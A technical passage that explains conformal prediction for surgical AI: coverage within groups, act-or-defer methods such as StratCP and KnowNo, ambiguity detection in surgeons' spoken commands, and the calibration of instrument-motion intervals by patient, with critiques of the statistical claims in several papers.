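The term 1{…} equals one if the set contains the true answer and zero otherwise. If h is one for patients over 70 and zero for everyone else, the condition means coverage among patients over 70 is exactly 1 − α. Gibbs and colleagues (2025) showed how to calibrate for a collection of such functions at once, so a patient can count towards both an age group and a hospital without the team having to find enough patients for every combination of the two. The richer the collection, the more calibration data the method needs to keep the sets small.

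All these methods require either knowing a new patient's group or, when the groups are classes, testing each class in turn. Neither is possible for some important groups, such as the videos on which a panel of experts would disagree.

### Errors among the cases on which the system acts

An obvious rule for a surgical robot is to act when the prediction set contains one answer and otherwise ask the surgeon. Suppose that 100 cases turn out like this:

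| Prediction set | Cases | Sets without the true answer | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 60 | 8 | 13% |
| Two answers | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| All cases | 100 | 10 | 10% |

Coverage is exactly the 90% target, but the robot is wrong in eight of the 60 single-answer cases it acts on, or 13%. As with any other group, the guarantee does not apply to these cases separately. They make up 60% of the total, so their error rate could have been as high as 0.1/0.6, about 17%, if every miss had fallen among them. A more cautious robot that acted on only one case in five could be wrong in half of those cases under the same guarantee.

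Calibrating within the group of cases that get a single answer is harder than it would be for patients over 70, because any change to the threshold also changes which cases are in the group.

Tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether the critical view of safety is present, are the worst case. A set that contains both answers can't be wrong, so every miss comes from a set with one answer or none. Mehrtens and colleagues give two ways in which such a system could reach 90% coverage. In the first, 80% of cases get a correct single answer, 10% get a wrong single answer and 10% get both answers, so about 11% of the single answers are wrong. In the second, 90% of cases get both answers and 10% get a wrong single answer, so all of the single answers are wrong.

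Real models are rarely that bad. On the skin-lesion images, the single-answer sets contained the correct answer more often than the target required. Mehrtens and colleagues attribute this to the network usually being more confident on easy images than on hard ones. They object to several medical papers that keep only single-answer sets to raise accuracy, including *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, a study of prostate tissue. They argue that the conformal step does not control accuracy in those sets and has no advantage over simply choosing the network's most confident predictions.

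For that purpose they recommend selective classification. The system answers only if its highest probability is at least a cutoff λ. The team uses labelled cases to choose λ so that, with confidence 1 − δ, the accuracy among answered cases is at least 1 − α. That accuracy is the relevant quantity for a robot that acts on some cases and hands over the rest. But the method can need a lot of data, because a strict cutoff leaves few cases for estimating it. On CAMELYON17, a dataset of tissue images with and without tumour, the method could guarantee a higher accuracy with 10,000 calibration images than with 1,000.

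### StratCP and separate guarantees for acting and deferring

Ying Jin, Intae Moon and Marinka Zitnik developed StratCP, a method for dealing with the selection problem within the conformal framework. According to Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer*, StratCP uses the outputs of an existing medical model, without retraining it, to divide patients into two groups. Clinicians can act immediately on the predictions for one group and defer the other for further tests or expert review. Each group has its own guarantee, provided that the labelled calibration cases come from the setting where clinicians will use the model.

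For the patients selected for action, StratCP limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong predictions among those selected. The selection builds on a method that Jin and Candès published in 2023. In simplified form, each new patient gets a p-value:

p = (1 + the number of calibration cases at least as confident as the new one for which the action would have been wrong) / (n + 1)

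A small p-value means that the model was rarely this confident about a wrong action. StratCP then sets a cutoff that depends on how many patients would pass it. Suppose that in 19 of 999 calibration cases, the model's confidence was above the cutoff but the action would have been wrong. The same should happen for about 20 in 1,000 new patients, or 2%, which is two errors in a batch of 100. If 40 of those 100 patients are above the cutoff, the expected error rate among them is 2/40, or 5%. If only 20 are above it, the rate is 10%, and the cutoff has to rise to stay within a 5% limit.

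The deferred patients are harder cases than average, so a threshold computed from all the calibration cases may not suit them. StratCP applies the same action rule to the calibration cases and computes the threshold for the prediction sets only from those it would have deferred. Coverage then holds among deferred patients as a group. An optional step uses clinical guidelines to put related conditions, such as neighbouring grades of the same disease, in the same set.

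Jin and colleagues tested the method on images of the eye and of brain tumours with a limit of 5%. One comparison was standard conformal prediction, which, as Jin, Moon and Zitnik, in *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, specify, counted a prediction as confident whenever the set had a single answer. Its results differed by task:

- In recognizing a mutation in the IDH gene, which helps to classify brain tumours, 9.6% of the mutation calls from standard conformal prediction were wrong, almost twice the limit. With StratCP the figure was 4.6%.
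- In telling apart 39 eye conditions, standard conformal prediction kept within the limit at 4.0%. StratCP came closer to it, at 4.8%, and selected more patients, about 119 on average against 98.

The IDH result shows that the selection problem occurs with real medical data. The task has only two possible answers, so a prediction set containing both can't miss, and all the misses fall among the other sets. This may explain part of the excess. For the eye conditions, the simple rule would have been safe but somewhat wasteful. A team can't tell from coverage alone which situation it is in, and would have to measure the errors among the cases on which its system acts.

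StratCP also predicted which patients with diffuse glioma, a type of brain tumour, would survive at least 18 months. It was right for 95.4% of the patients it selected, compared with 77.7% for a rule that used the model's most probable answer. A version for hospital records, also called *Act or Defer*, had its largest gains on rarer and higher-stakes classes. Prospective trials have not yet been done.

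Using the method in surgery would raise a further difficulty because the false discovery rate describes a batch of patients, such as those in an image archive, whereas a robot about to clip a duct must decide immediately about one patient. For one patient, the rate is the probability that the system acts and is wrong, since a system that does nothing makes no false discovery. If that probability is limited to 5%, a robot that acts in one case out of five could still be wrong in a quarter of its actions. For single decisions, the team can estimate more directly how often the robot's actions are wrong by fixing a cutoff beforehand and testing it on enough past cases above that cutoff, as in selective classification.

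## Letting a surgical robot act or ask the surgeon

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) proposed a rule for robots that plan their next step with a large language model. The robot acts if its prediction set contains one option, and otherwise asks a person. They called the method KnowNo. Schmidgall and colleagues cite it in their proposal for surgical robots, and a team at Nagoya University has applied a similar rule to a surgeon's spoken commands.

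### How KnowNo chooses between acting and asking

In one KnowNo example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave while a plastic bowl and a metal bowl stand on the counter. The instruction could mean either one, and the metal bowl could start a fire. KnowNo handles such cases in four steps.

1. The language model receives the instruction and a text description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps, A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
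2. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. Its probability for each letter serves as the confidence in that option. (The probability of a whole written sentence would be a poor measure, because it depends heavily on the sentence's length.)
3. Every option with a probability of at least 1 − q enters the prediction set, where q is the usual conformal threshold.
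4. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, a person chooses.

Suppose a surgeon says "clip it" while both the cystic duct and the cystic artery are exposed. If the model gives the duct a probability of 0.52 and the artery 0.37, and the cutoff is 0.25, both are in the prediction set and the robot asks which one to clip. If the duct had a probability of 0.90, it would be the only structure in the set, and the robot would clip it without asking.

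Ren and colleagues use coverage to guarantee a task completion rate. If the right option is in the set, the robot carries it out when it is the only option, and otherwise the person picks it from the list. The task can therefore fail only if the right option is missing, which happens in at most a fraction α of cases. They calibrated on 400 scenarios and made the threshold stricter so that the completion rate would hold with 99% confidence for their particular calibration set. By the beta distribution for realized coverage, guaranteeing 85% completion at that confidence requires an average coverage of about 89%.

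The proof assumes that the text describes the scene correctly and that the robot can carry out whatever step is chosen. The experiments on real robots show how much the second assumption matters:

| Experiment | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting toy food, no help | none | 41% | 38% | none |
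| Kitchen tasks, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks, no help | none | 62% | 51% | none |

In the kitchen, the plans met the 85% target but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, because a robot can fail to carry out a correct plan. A surgical robot would have the same problem if it chose the right duct and then misplaced the clip.

The robots also asked for help often, though less than they would have under a simpler rule that adds options until their raw probabilities reach a chosen total. With that rule tuned to give equally good plans, the food-sorting robot asked at 72% of steps instead of 58%. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E whatever they contained, the plans were still right 87% of the time, but the share of kitchen tasks with a request for help rose from 67% to 86%. The guarantee is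 supposed to hold with a poor model because the robot asks for help more often, but few surgeons would put up with so many requests.

The guaranteed success rate includes tasks completed with help, so the robot can meet it and still often be wrong when its prediction set contains a single answer and it acts without asking. The kitchen robot acted alone in a third of its tasks, so an overall failure rate of 15% would allow nearly half of those choices to be wrong.

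### What the person has to get right

The proof also assumes that the person always answers correctly, by choosing the right option if the robot lists it and stopping the robot if it doesn't. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their food-sorting experiment simulated a person with fixed preferences, so wrong answers about those preferences were unlikely.

The surgeon can answer the robot's question wrongly. If the robot asks in 67% of cases and the surgeon answers wrongly in 5% of those, up to 3.4% of all cases fail because of wrong answers, and the guaranteed completion rate falls from 85% to about 82%. The loss could easily be larger in gallbladder surgery. Most of the bile duct injuries that Mascagni and colleagues describe came from a visual illusion, and a robot that asks "which of these is the cystic duct?" is likely to ask when the anatomy confuses the surgeon too. If the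 illusion leads the surgeon to the wrong answer, the patient can be harmed even when the prediction set contains the right one.

A person asked "which bowl do you mean?" knows the answer, because the question is about what they want. The act-or-ask rule is better justified for such questions, including where to point the camera, than for questions about anatomy.

### Robots that output movements instead of options

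Schmidgall and colleagues propose using vision-language-action models for surgery, which convert images and an instruction directly into movements, and they describe KnowNo as an example. But KnowNo chooses among steps described in words and leaves the movement to other software. A vision-language-action model has no short list of options to count, and its errors often build up gradually, for example when a gripper drifts away from its target (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025, *INSIGHT*).

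Karli and colleagues tried a conformal threshold on the entropy of such a model's output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. They set the threshold to miss at most 20% of the steps at which an expert judged that the robot needed help. On 160 runs of four kitchen tasks, it flagged 82% of those steps, as intended, but only 32% of its requests for help were justified, and its overall accuracy was 48%. A small network trained on the expert's labels flagged 78% of the steps, and 80% of its requests were justified.

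They conclude that conformal prediction is not competitive here. That result probably reflects the choice of entropy as a score more than the conformal step. A team could use the number the trained network outputs for each step as the nonconformity score and get both the network's better discrimination and the coverage guarantee.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, bring back the list of options by generating it from the robot's own movements. Their system draws ten possible movement sequences from the robot's control model, predicts the result of each with a second model, and describes the results in words. A vision-language model then picks the description that fits the instruction, or "none of the above". The prediction set leads to one of three responses:

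- If it contains a single movement, the robot carries it out.
- If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person wants.
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to take over and correct the movement, and later learns from the correction.

Unlike KnowNo, this distinguishes an unclear instruction from a task the robot can't do. With 80 calibration cases and 40 test cases, the best version of the system generally reached its 85% target. When the robot had to put a cup in one of two bins, people controlled it for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when they watched and chose when to intervene.

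The guarantee holds only if the descriptions match what the movements would do. That assumption is reasonable for a cup but much stronger for tissue that stretches, tears and bleeds. Schmidgall and colleagues say simulation cannot yet reproduce such tissue.

Other recent systems use conformal prediction for narrower purposes, and their guarantees are easy to misread. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) calculates an upper bound on how far each candidate movement deviates from an expert's, and the robot executes the candidate with the lowest bound. The conformal correction adds the same amount to every candidate's bound, so it does not affect which one the robot chooses. Lyu and colleagues make clear that the bound holds for an individual candidate drawn at random. It may not hold for the candidate the robot executes, which can have the lowest bound because the model has underestimated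 its deviation.

*FailureSpot* (2026) raises an alarm when a failure score exceeds a threshold that changes during the task. The threshold is calibrated on successful runs of familiar tasks, so the conformal guarantee limits false alarms during successful runs but not missed failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) keeps its threshold constant because some of its tasks vary too much in length for a changing one. Surgical operations pose the same problem because their length also varies.

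### Five evaluators for a surgeon's commands

The two Nagoya studies examine the surgeon's words rather than the robot's movements. In *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots*, Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025) tested whether language models can tell a clear command, such as "Set the endoscope EE_1 to a viewing angle of 30 degrees downward", from an ambiguous one, such as "Adjust the position slightly and proceed".

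The same language model scores each command five times, with five different prompts, from 0 (clear) to 10 (highly ambiguous). One prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning about the command as a whole. The others look for unclear wording, missing context, an incomplete procedure, and ambiguity that could endanger the patient. If μ is the mean of the five scores and σ² their variance, the nonconformity score for a class c (ambiguous or non-ambiguous) is

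s_c = |μ − m_c| + 0.5·σ²

where m_c is the average of μ among the calibration commands of that class. A command fits a class badly if its mean is far from what is usual there or if the five evaluators disagree.

The system then computes a p-value for each class from 40 labelled calibration commands and compares it with α = 0.1. It treats a command as clear only if the p-value for "ambiguous" is at most 0.1 and the p-value for "non-ambiguous" is above 0.1. In the reverse case it calls the command ambiguous, and if both p-values fall on the same side of 0.1, it calls the command uncertain. An ambiguous or uncertain command can trigger a request for clarification, for which another language model writes a short prompt such as "Specify the location of the tissue to be cut".

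The robot executes a command only if the separate p-value for "ambiguous" is 0.1 or less, so it executes at most 10% of ambiguous commands if they are exchangeable with those in the calibration set. Poor evaluators would only make the robot ask more often.

Davila and colleagues tested two language models on 20 ambiguous and 20 clear commands:

| Language model | Ambiguous commands caught | Clear commands recognized | Accuracy |
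|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 82.5% |

The two systems executed four (20%) and three (15%) of the 20 ambiguous commands, above the 10% limit. With so few commands, this could be chance. If the calibration set also contained 20 ambiguous commands, random variation in the two sets would produce four or more such errors in about 17% of experiments, and three or more in about 30%. Four errors in 20 are compatible with a true error rate of about 6% to 44%, so the test can neither confirm nor refute the guarantee.

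It is also unclear whether every miss was an ambiguous command that the robot would have executed. The rule has three outcomes, but the paper reports counts for only two and does not explain how it counted the uncertain commands. It also does not state whether the 40 test commands were different from the 40 calibration commands.

If the team tested the system on the calibration commands themselves and the evaluators gave the same scores both times, each command would count itself in its own p-value. With 20 ambiguous commands, the lowest possible p-value would be 2/21 (0.095) and the next 3/21 (0.143). At most one ambiguous command could have been executed, so nearly all the misses would have to be uncertain outcomes that the team counted as errors. The test would not measure whether the guarantee holds for new commands.

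If the test commands were new, the rule should call at most about 10% of clear commands ambiguous outright. Llama failed to recognize eight of the 20 clear commands, so most of the eight were probably labeled uncertain. The team may well have counted uncertain commands as ambiguous, since both lead to a question. In that case, the robot would have executed all four of the ambiguous commands missed with Llama and all three missed with Gemma.

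The results for each type of ambiguity don't match the totals, and they are worse. With five commands of each type, the reported rates imply that Llama caught 12 of the 20, not 16, and that Gemma caught 16, not 17. Llama's eight misses would be hard to attribute to chance, which would produce that many in only about 1% of experiments. Each model also caught only three of the five commands whose ambiguity could endanger the patient. The 10% limit applies to ambiguous commands as a whole, not to the dangerous ones separately.

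A smaller flaw is that the class average m_c used in the score comes from the same commands that supply the calibration scores. This makes those scores a little too low, so the robot will execute somewhat more ambiguous commands than the limit allows. The weight of 0.5 on the variance may have the same problem, because the team chose it in preliminary tuning and doesn't say which data they used.

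### Requests that only the image can resolve

A command such as "cut" may be ambiguous as text but clear to anyone who can see the operation. In *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery*, the same three researchers added the endoscope image. One model identifies the instruments and organs in view, and another checks the request against a list of what each tool can do to each tissue. The second model flags a missing tool, an impossible action or an unclear target, and the nonconformity score is based on these flags.

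The team paired 180 scenes from Cholec80, a public collection of gallbladder videos, with spoken requests of three kinds. Some requests were clear, some were ambiguous but resolvable from the image, and some were ambiguous even with the image. All 60 resolvable requests went into the test, with these results:

- The system correctly worked out what the surgeon meant in 35 cases (58%).
- It failed to resolve the ambiguity in nine (15%).
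- It flagged 16 as uncertain (27%).

The paper presents the conformal step as a safety guarantee and credits it with avoiding potentially unsafe actions in the 16 uncertain cases. But the calibration set consisted of the other 120 requests, which were either clear or impossible to resolve, while the team tested requests that were unclear but resolvable. The p-value for "ambiguous" compares a request with the irresolvable ones, and the p-value for "non-ambiguous" compares it with the clear ones. The tested requests aren't exchangeable with either group, so the rank argument doesn't apply and the 10% limit isn't guaranteed.

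The gap matters most when the system resolves a request wrongly. Suppose the surgeon says "cut" and means the adhesion on the left, but the reasoning model selects the cystic duct. The model raises no flags because a cutting tool is present, the action is possible and a target has been found. The system therefore treats the request as clear, and the robot cuts the duct. The system could make this kind of error on every resolvable request without violating any guarantee that the calibration set supports.

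The published outcomes have no category for wrong commands that the robot executed, and there may have been none. Even if all 35 resolved requests were right, that result would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8%.

A different calibration would fix the problem. The team could set aside some of the resolvable requests, run the system on them, and label each proposed command right or wrong. A p-value computed among the wrong commands would then limit how often the robot executes a wrong command. For α = 0.1, the calibration set must include at least nine wrong commands. A good system produces few of these, so collecting nine could take hundreds of requests.

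### Errors over a whole operation

The 10% limit in the Nagoya studies applies to one command at a time. If a surgeon gives five ambiguous commands during an operation and the robot has an independent 10% chance of executing each, the chance that it executes at least one is 41%.

As with the 17 tasks of clipping and cutting, small error rates add up over any sequence of decisions. Suppose a robot makes 20 decisions in an operation, each with a coverage of 95%. If the errors are independent, all 20 sets contain the right answer in only

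0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

or 36% of operations. Coverage at each step doesn't even guarantee that much. If all the errors fell in the same few operations, 95% of operations would be free of them. If the errors never coincided, every operation would contain exactly one, since 20 × 5% is 100%.

A team can get a guarantee for the whole operation by dividing the accepted error equally among the decisions. For an overall target of 90%, each of the 20 decisions is allowed an error of 0.5% (0.1/20) and so needs 99.5% coverage. The chance of any error in the operation is then at most 10%, whether or not the errors are independent. But an error level of 0.5% requires at least 199 calibration cases for each decision, and each operation supplies only one, so the team needs at least 199 operations. The robot that removed appendixes from rabbits produced five outputs a second for up to 34 seconds. Counting each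 output as a decision gives up to 170 decisions, which would need at least 1,699 operations.

Ren and colleagues avoid this by treating the whole sequence as one case. They score each sequence by its worst step, the one where the model gave the right option the lowest probability. The score is one minus that probability. They compute the threshold q from these scores in the usual way, and the robot applies it at every step. All the sets in a new sequence contain the right option exactly when the sequence's score is at most q. The rank argument therefore covers the whole sequence, and nine operations are enough for a target of 90%. The steps within an operation can depend on each other in any way, because only the operations have to be exchangeable.

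This saves calibration cases, but the robot will still ask often. In the earlier phase recognition example, which used one frame from each operation, a phase needed a probability of at least 0.28 to enter the set. If the team kept the worst score from 20 frames per operation, the required probability might fall to 0.07, and the frame that had two phases in its set would have three. If errors at different steps are independent, the threshold is about as strict as with equal division. The method does better when the difficult steps cluster in a few operations, because the worst scores in the others then stay low.

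The calibration sequences must also follow the correct path, with the right action at every step before the next decision. This works because a new operation resembles the calibration sequences until the robot or the surgeon makes a mistake, after which it may differ from them. The guarantee limits how often an operation contains a mistake, but it does not cover how well the robot performs afterwards.

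Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, include the robot's mistakes in the calibration. They train a network to estimate how far each movement deviates from an expert's, and the robot asks for help when the estimate exceeds a threshold. They test several thresholds by having the robot perform complete tasks with each one and counting the failures. A threshold qualifies if a robot that failed at the maximum acceptable rate would be unlikely to fail so few times. They then choose the qualifying threshold with the fewest requests for help. This is risk control, which limits a specified error rate, here the share of failed tasks, instead of the share of prediction sets that omit the correct answer.

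In simulation, with another trained model answering as the expert, the robots met their targets in 11 of 12 settings. In the other, they completed 78.9% of tasks against a target of 80%. The timing of requests for help mattered. With one of the three robot models, average success rose from 62.8% without help to 72.0%, but only to 65.5% when the robot asked equally often at random moments. However, the three models asked for help at 21% to 49% of decisions on average, and their targets were between 35% and 80%, far below what would be acceptable in surgery.

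Higher targets would take many operations to certify. Suppose a team is choosing among 20 thresholds and wants to show with 90% confidence that the robot fails in at most 5% of operations. For a threshold to qualify, the team would need at least 104 operations with no failures. Each threshold needs its own operations, because a robot that asks at different moments ends up in different situations, so testing all 20 would take at least 2,080. That is routine in simulation but would be a very large project with pig gallbladders. Liu and colleagues also require recalibration whenever the robot adds the expert's corrections to its memory, since the new memory changes how it behaves.

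## Intervals for the next movement of a surgical instrument

A system that forecasts movement has to give a range instead of a list of options. Sangalli and colleagues calculated such ranges for operations on the pituitary gland, which the surgeon reaches through the nose with an endoscope. To their knowledge, they were the first to use conformal prediction in surgical guidance. Their study is useful mainly because it illustrates two problems: a forecast of movement has to get both direction and length right, and thousands of video frames can come from very few patients.

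### The forecasting task and its data

The system takes recorded video, and a detector draws boxes around the instrument and the anatomical structures in each of 64 frames. A second network uses these boxes to forecast how the instrument's box will move over the next eight frames. The movements of the box's centre are added up to give a single arrow. Sangalli and colleagues predict the arrow's direction as an angle and its length relative to the size of the image. On average, the forecast is off by 47° in direction and 0.2 in length.

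The network's design comes from *Anatomy Might Be All You Need* (Sarwin, Carretta and colleagues, 2025), which sorted movements into up, down, left and right. The network in that study predicted the correct direction for 38% of movements, compared with 25% for guessing, and for 61% of movements longer than a tenth of the image. The "true" movements come from the same detector rather than from hand labels. The detector's boxes jitter from frame to frame, so an instrument at rest can seem to move in a random direction. Both the accuracy in that study and the coverage in the conformal one are therefore measured against the detector's output, which can differ from the instrument's actual movement.

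The conformal study used data from 144 operations on different patients, recorded over ten years at several centres. Sangalli and colleagues used 77 operations for the detector and 57 for the forecasting network and its quantile layers. They used six of the remaining ten for calibration and four for testing.

They compared fixed-width intervals with conformalized quantile regression, whose intervals vary in width with the input, and repeated each experiment 20 times with reshuffled calibration and test sets. These are the results for a 70% target, with standard deviations across the repeats:

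| What the intervals should contain | Fixed width: coverage | Fixed width: size | Quantile regression: coverage | Quantile regression: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 69.8% ± 2.3 | 112° | 69.4% ± 2.8 | 104° |
| Length | 67.9% ± 12.9 | 0.31 | 69.2% ± 9.8 | 0.24 |
| Both, uncorrected | 43.8% ± 9.0 | – | 45.8% ± 6.9 | – |
| Both, Bonferroni | 67.8% ± 6.4 | 212°, 0.50 | 70.0% ± 6.0 | 213°, 0.21 |
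| Both, Šidák | 65.4% ± 7.7 | 200°, 0.46 | 67.7% ± 6.2 | 201°, 0.19 |
| Both, max-rank | 68.3% ± 7.7 | 206°, 0.48 | 68.9% ± 4.0 | 205°, 0.20 |

Taken separately, the intervals came close to the target coverage on average, but coverage of length varied widely between splits. With the fixed-width method, a split only one standard deviation below average would have covered about 55% of lengths. Sangalli and colleagues attribute the variation to surgeons taking instruments out of view, which makes the measured length jump.

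### Covering direction and length together

The arrow is right only if both intervals contain the truth, and without correction this happened less than half the time. The union bound explains how far the guarantee can fall. The chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the separate chances:

P(direction or length missed) ≤ 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6

This leaves a guaranteed joint coverage of only 40%. Actual joint coverage depends on how often direction and length fail on the same forecast. It would be 70% if they always failed together and 49% if they failed independently. The observed joint coverage was lower than both, at 44–46%. At a 60% target it was 31–33%, again below the 36% expected if failures were independent. So direction and length seem to fail together less often than they would by chance.

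Jitter may be the reason, because it makes the direction of a short movement hard to predict but hardly affects its length. A long movement has a clearer direction and more room for error in length. The gaps are small compared with the variation between repeats, so this is only a plausible explanation.

The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error equally among the m quantities, as in the earlier example of 20 decisions in one operation. With two quantities and α = 0.3, each interval must reach 85% coverage, which guarantees that both contain their true values at least 70% of the time. By the union bound, this guarantee holds however the misses are related, although *Max-Rank* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2023) lists Bonferroni among corrections that presume independence.

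The Šidák correction does rely on independence. It gives each interval the error level

1 − (1 − α)^(1/m) = 1 − √0.7 ≈ 0.163

so that two independent intervals have a joint coverage of exactly 70%. The intervals are slightly narrower than with Bonferroni. If the misses avoid each other, however, joint coverage falls short, which could explain why Šidák had the lowest corrected coverage with both methods.

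Max-rank, which Timans and colleagues developed, learns from the calibration cases how the errors are related:

1. Rank the n direction errors from 1 to n, and do the same for the length errors.
2. For each case, keep the higher of its two ranks.
3. Take the k-th smallest of these numbers, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, and call it r.
4. Use the r-th smallest direction error and the r-th smallest length error as the two thresholds.

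If the same cases are hard in both respects, the two ranks agree, r equals k, and the intervals need no widening. The more the ranks disagree, the higher r becomes. Timans and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't improve on Bonferroni when the errors are negatively related, as they may be here. In their simulations with unrelated quantities, the method needed roughly 100 calibration cases per quantity to keep the error rate at its target.

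Sangalli and colleagues describe max-rank as working on ranks, but they also rescale both errors to a range from 0 to 1, which ranking doesn't need. Their max-rank figures for the 60% and 70% targets probably come from different calculations. With fixed-width intervals, the 60% target gave widths of 106° for direction and 0.83 for length, while the 70% target gave 206° and 0.48. A higher target can't narrow the length interval if the calculation stays the same. At 60%, half the width of each interval is 29% of the largest possible error (180° for direction and √2 for length), which is what rescaling without ranking would produce. At 70%, the shares are 57% for direction and 17% for length.

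The team could more simply combine the errors before calibration, which would make a correction unnecessary. It could divide each error by its typical size in the training data and use the larger result as the nonconformity score, much as Ren and colleagues score a whole sequence of decisions by its worst step. The choice of scale would affect the region's shape but not its coverage.

### What a 212-degree interval can tell a surgeon

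With the Bonferroni correction, the direction interval spans more than half a circle, and the pair of intervals still fails to cover three movements in ten. The direction interval is still somewhat informative. If instruments moved in all directions equally often, an interval chosen without looking at the video would need to span 306° to contain 85% of directions, and the forecast interval is about a third narrower. For a horizontal movement in an image 1,920 pixels wide, the length interval from quantile regression spans about 400 pixels, and the fixed-width interval spans half the image's width.

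This information would probably not change what a surgeon does. At 25 frames a second, the forecast covers about a third of a second, which leaves almost no time to look at a display and react. A robot could react faster, but the interval rules out too few directions to guide its next movement.

MICCAI, the conference that accepted the paper, published the reviews and the team's replies. One reviewer objected that the corrected intervals might be too wide for precise work, and two pointed out that no surgeon had evaluated the output. Sangalli and colleagues conceded that the intervals are "not especially tight" and said that how to define "tight enough" is an open question. They agreed that evaluating the display is an essential next step.

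The team could define "tight enough" by the decision the prediction region supports. If the system should warn the surgeon when the instrument may be about to touch an artery, the region is tight enough when it usually excludes the artery while the surgeon is working elsewhere. Otherwise the warning would be on almost constantly. The detector already locates anatomical structures, so the team could use its existing videos to measure how often the region excludes the artery.

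The display is a heatmap that overlays the regions for coverage targets from 10% to 80%. In their reply, Sangalli and colleagues describe these as statistically guaranteed "safe" regions for movement. The guarantee concerns where the instrument went next in the recordings, not whether the region is safe. A region that contains this endpoint may also contain one of the carotid arteries, which run on either side of the pituitary. Widening an interval to improve its coverage makes it more likely to include an artery.

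Reviewers also asked why the study included no other measure of uncertainty, such as an ensemble. The team answered that running several networks would be too slow for live guidance. That is a reason not to use an ensemble during an operation, but the team could still have compared the methods on recorded video. One of the three reviewers still recommended rejection after the replies.

### Thousands of frames from six patients

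The coverage guarantee depends on exchangeability, and Sangalli and colleagues give two insufficient reasons for stating that their data are exchangeable. They sampled the calibration data at random, and their network forecasts each sequence without memory of earlier ones. Random sampling can make the patients exchangeable, but the procedure treats each short sequence of frames as a case. A network without memory still receives similar images from neighbouring moments of the same operation. No reviewer questioned the claim of exchangeability.

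The patient is the independent unit here. After leaving out the smallest movements, Sarwin and colleagues still had about 77,000 test sequences from 17 operations, or roughly 4,500 per patient. Suppose someone shuffled the sequences from six calibration patients together with one from a new patient. The new one would be easy to spot because it would be the only one without thousands of others from the same patient. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) make the same point about medical records in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*. An observation from a new patient is not exchangeable with pooled data if any earlier patient contributed more than one observation.

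An extreme case shows the size of the problem. Suppose every sequence within an operation had the same error and all six patients supplied equally many sequences. A threshold for 90% coverage would then be the largest of six patient errors, and a new patient would be below it with a probability of only 6/7, or 86%. Real errors vary within an operation. For thresholds that give each patient equal weight, Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, prove an average coverage of at least

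(1 − α) · K/(K + 1)

where K is the number of calibration patients. At a 70% target with six patients, this is 60%. Simple pooling gives longer videos more weight, so even this bound doesn't automatically apply to it.

An average loss of up to ten points of coverage is moderate. It is probably a bigger problem that coverage depends on which six patients are in the calibration set. If the 27,000 sequences were independent, realized coverage at a 70% target would vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. In the extreme case where all errors within an operation are identical, the standard deviation would be 16 points.

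The variation in coverage across the 20 reshufflings suggests where the real data lie between these extremes, although Sangalli and colleagues don't specify whether they shuffled patients or individual sequences. If they had shuffled thousands of sequences, coverage would have varied by less than one point. For fixed-width length intervals it varied by 13 points, as one would expect with about 30 independent calibration cases and 20 independent test cases. So they probably shuffled whole patients, and errors in length must differ a great deal from one patient to another. Coverage for direction varied by only two to three points, which suggests that errors in direction differ less between patients.

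Reshuffling also pulls the average towards the target, because the same ten patients alternate between calibration and testing. An average of 69% or 70% is therefore weak evidence about patients from another hospital. One reviewer praised the study for keeping patients separate across detection, forecasting and calibration. This prevents training data from making the errors look too small, but thousands of cases from six patients are still not independent.

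### Calibrating by patient

The simplest valid method is to draw one random sequence from each calibration patient and discard the rest, as in the earlier example with one frame from each of 19 operations. Dunn and colleagues call this "subsampling once". With six patients, it gives a finite threshold only for coverage targets up to 6/7, or about 86%.

This limit is stricter when two intervals must hold at once. With six patients, each interval's coverage target can't exceed 6/7 (86%), so the joint target under a Bonferroni correction can't exceed 5/7 (71%). The study's 70% target is just below that limit. The published heatmaps include Šidák-corrected regions for a joint target of 80%, which requires 89% coverage from each interval. This is more than six patients can guarantee, so the only valid region would be the whole image. Combining direction and length into one score would raise the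 limit on the joint target to 86%.

Subsampling once is wasteful, and its threshold depends heavily on the draw. Lee and colleagues avoid this with hierarchical conformal prediction, which uses every sequence but gives each patient the same total weight. If patient j has N_j sequences, each gets a weight of

1 / ((K + 1) · N_j)

A further weight of 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinite score, which stands in for the new patient. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. Dunn and colleagues had proposed a similar method, which repeatedly draws one sequence per patient and averages the p-values, but they could prove coverage of only 1 − 2α. Lee and colleagues proved the full 1 − α, provided group sizes are exchangeable too.

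With six patients, the infinite score has a seventh of the weight. For a 70% target, the threshold must therefore be at least as large as 82% of the calibration errors, with each patient weighted equally. For the 85% target that Bonferroni sets for direction, that share rises to 99.2%. Since jitter can produce errors in any direction, the direction interval would probably be close to a full circle. Subsampling once would give a narrower interval on average, but the interval could change considerably from one draw to the next.

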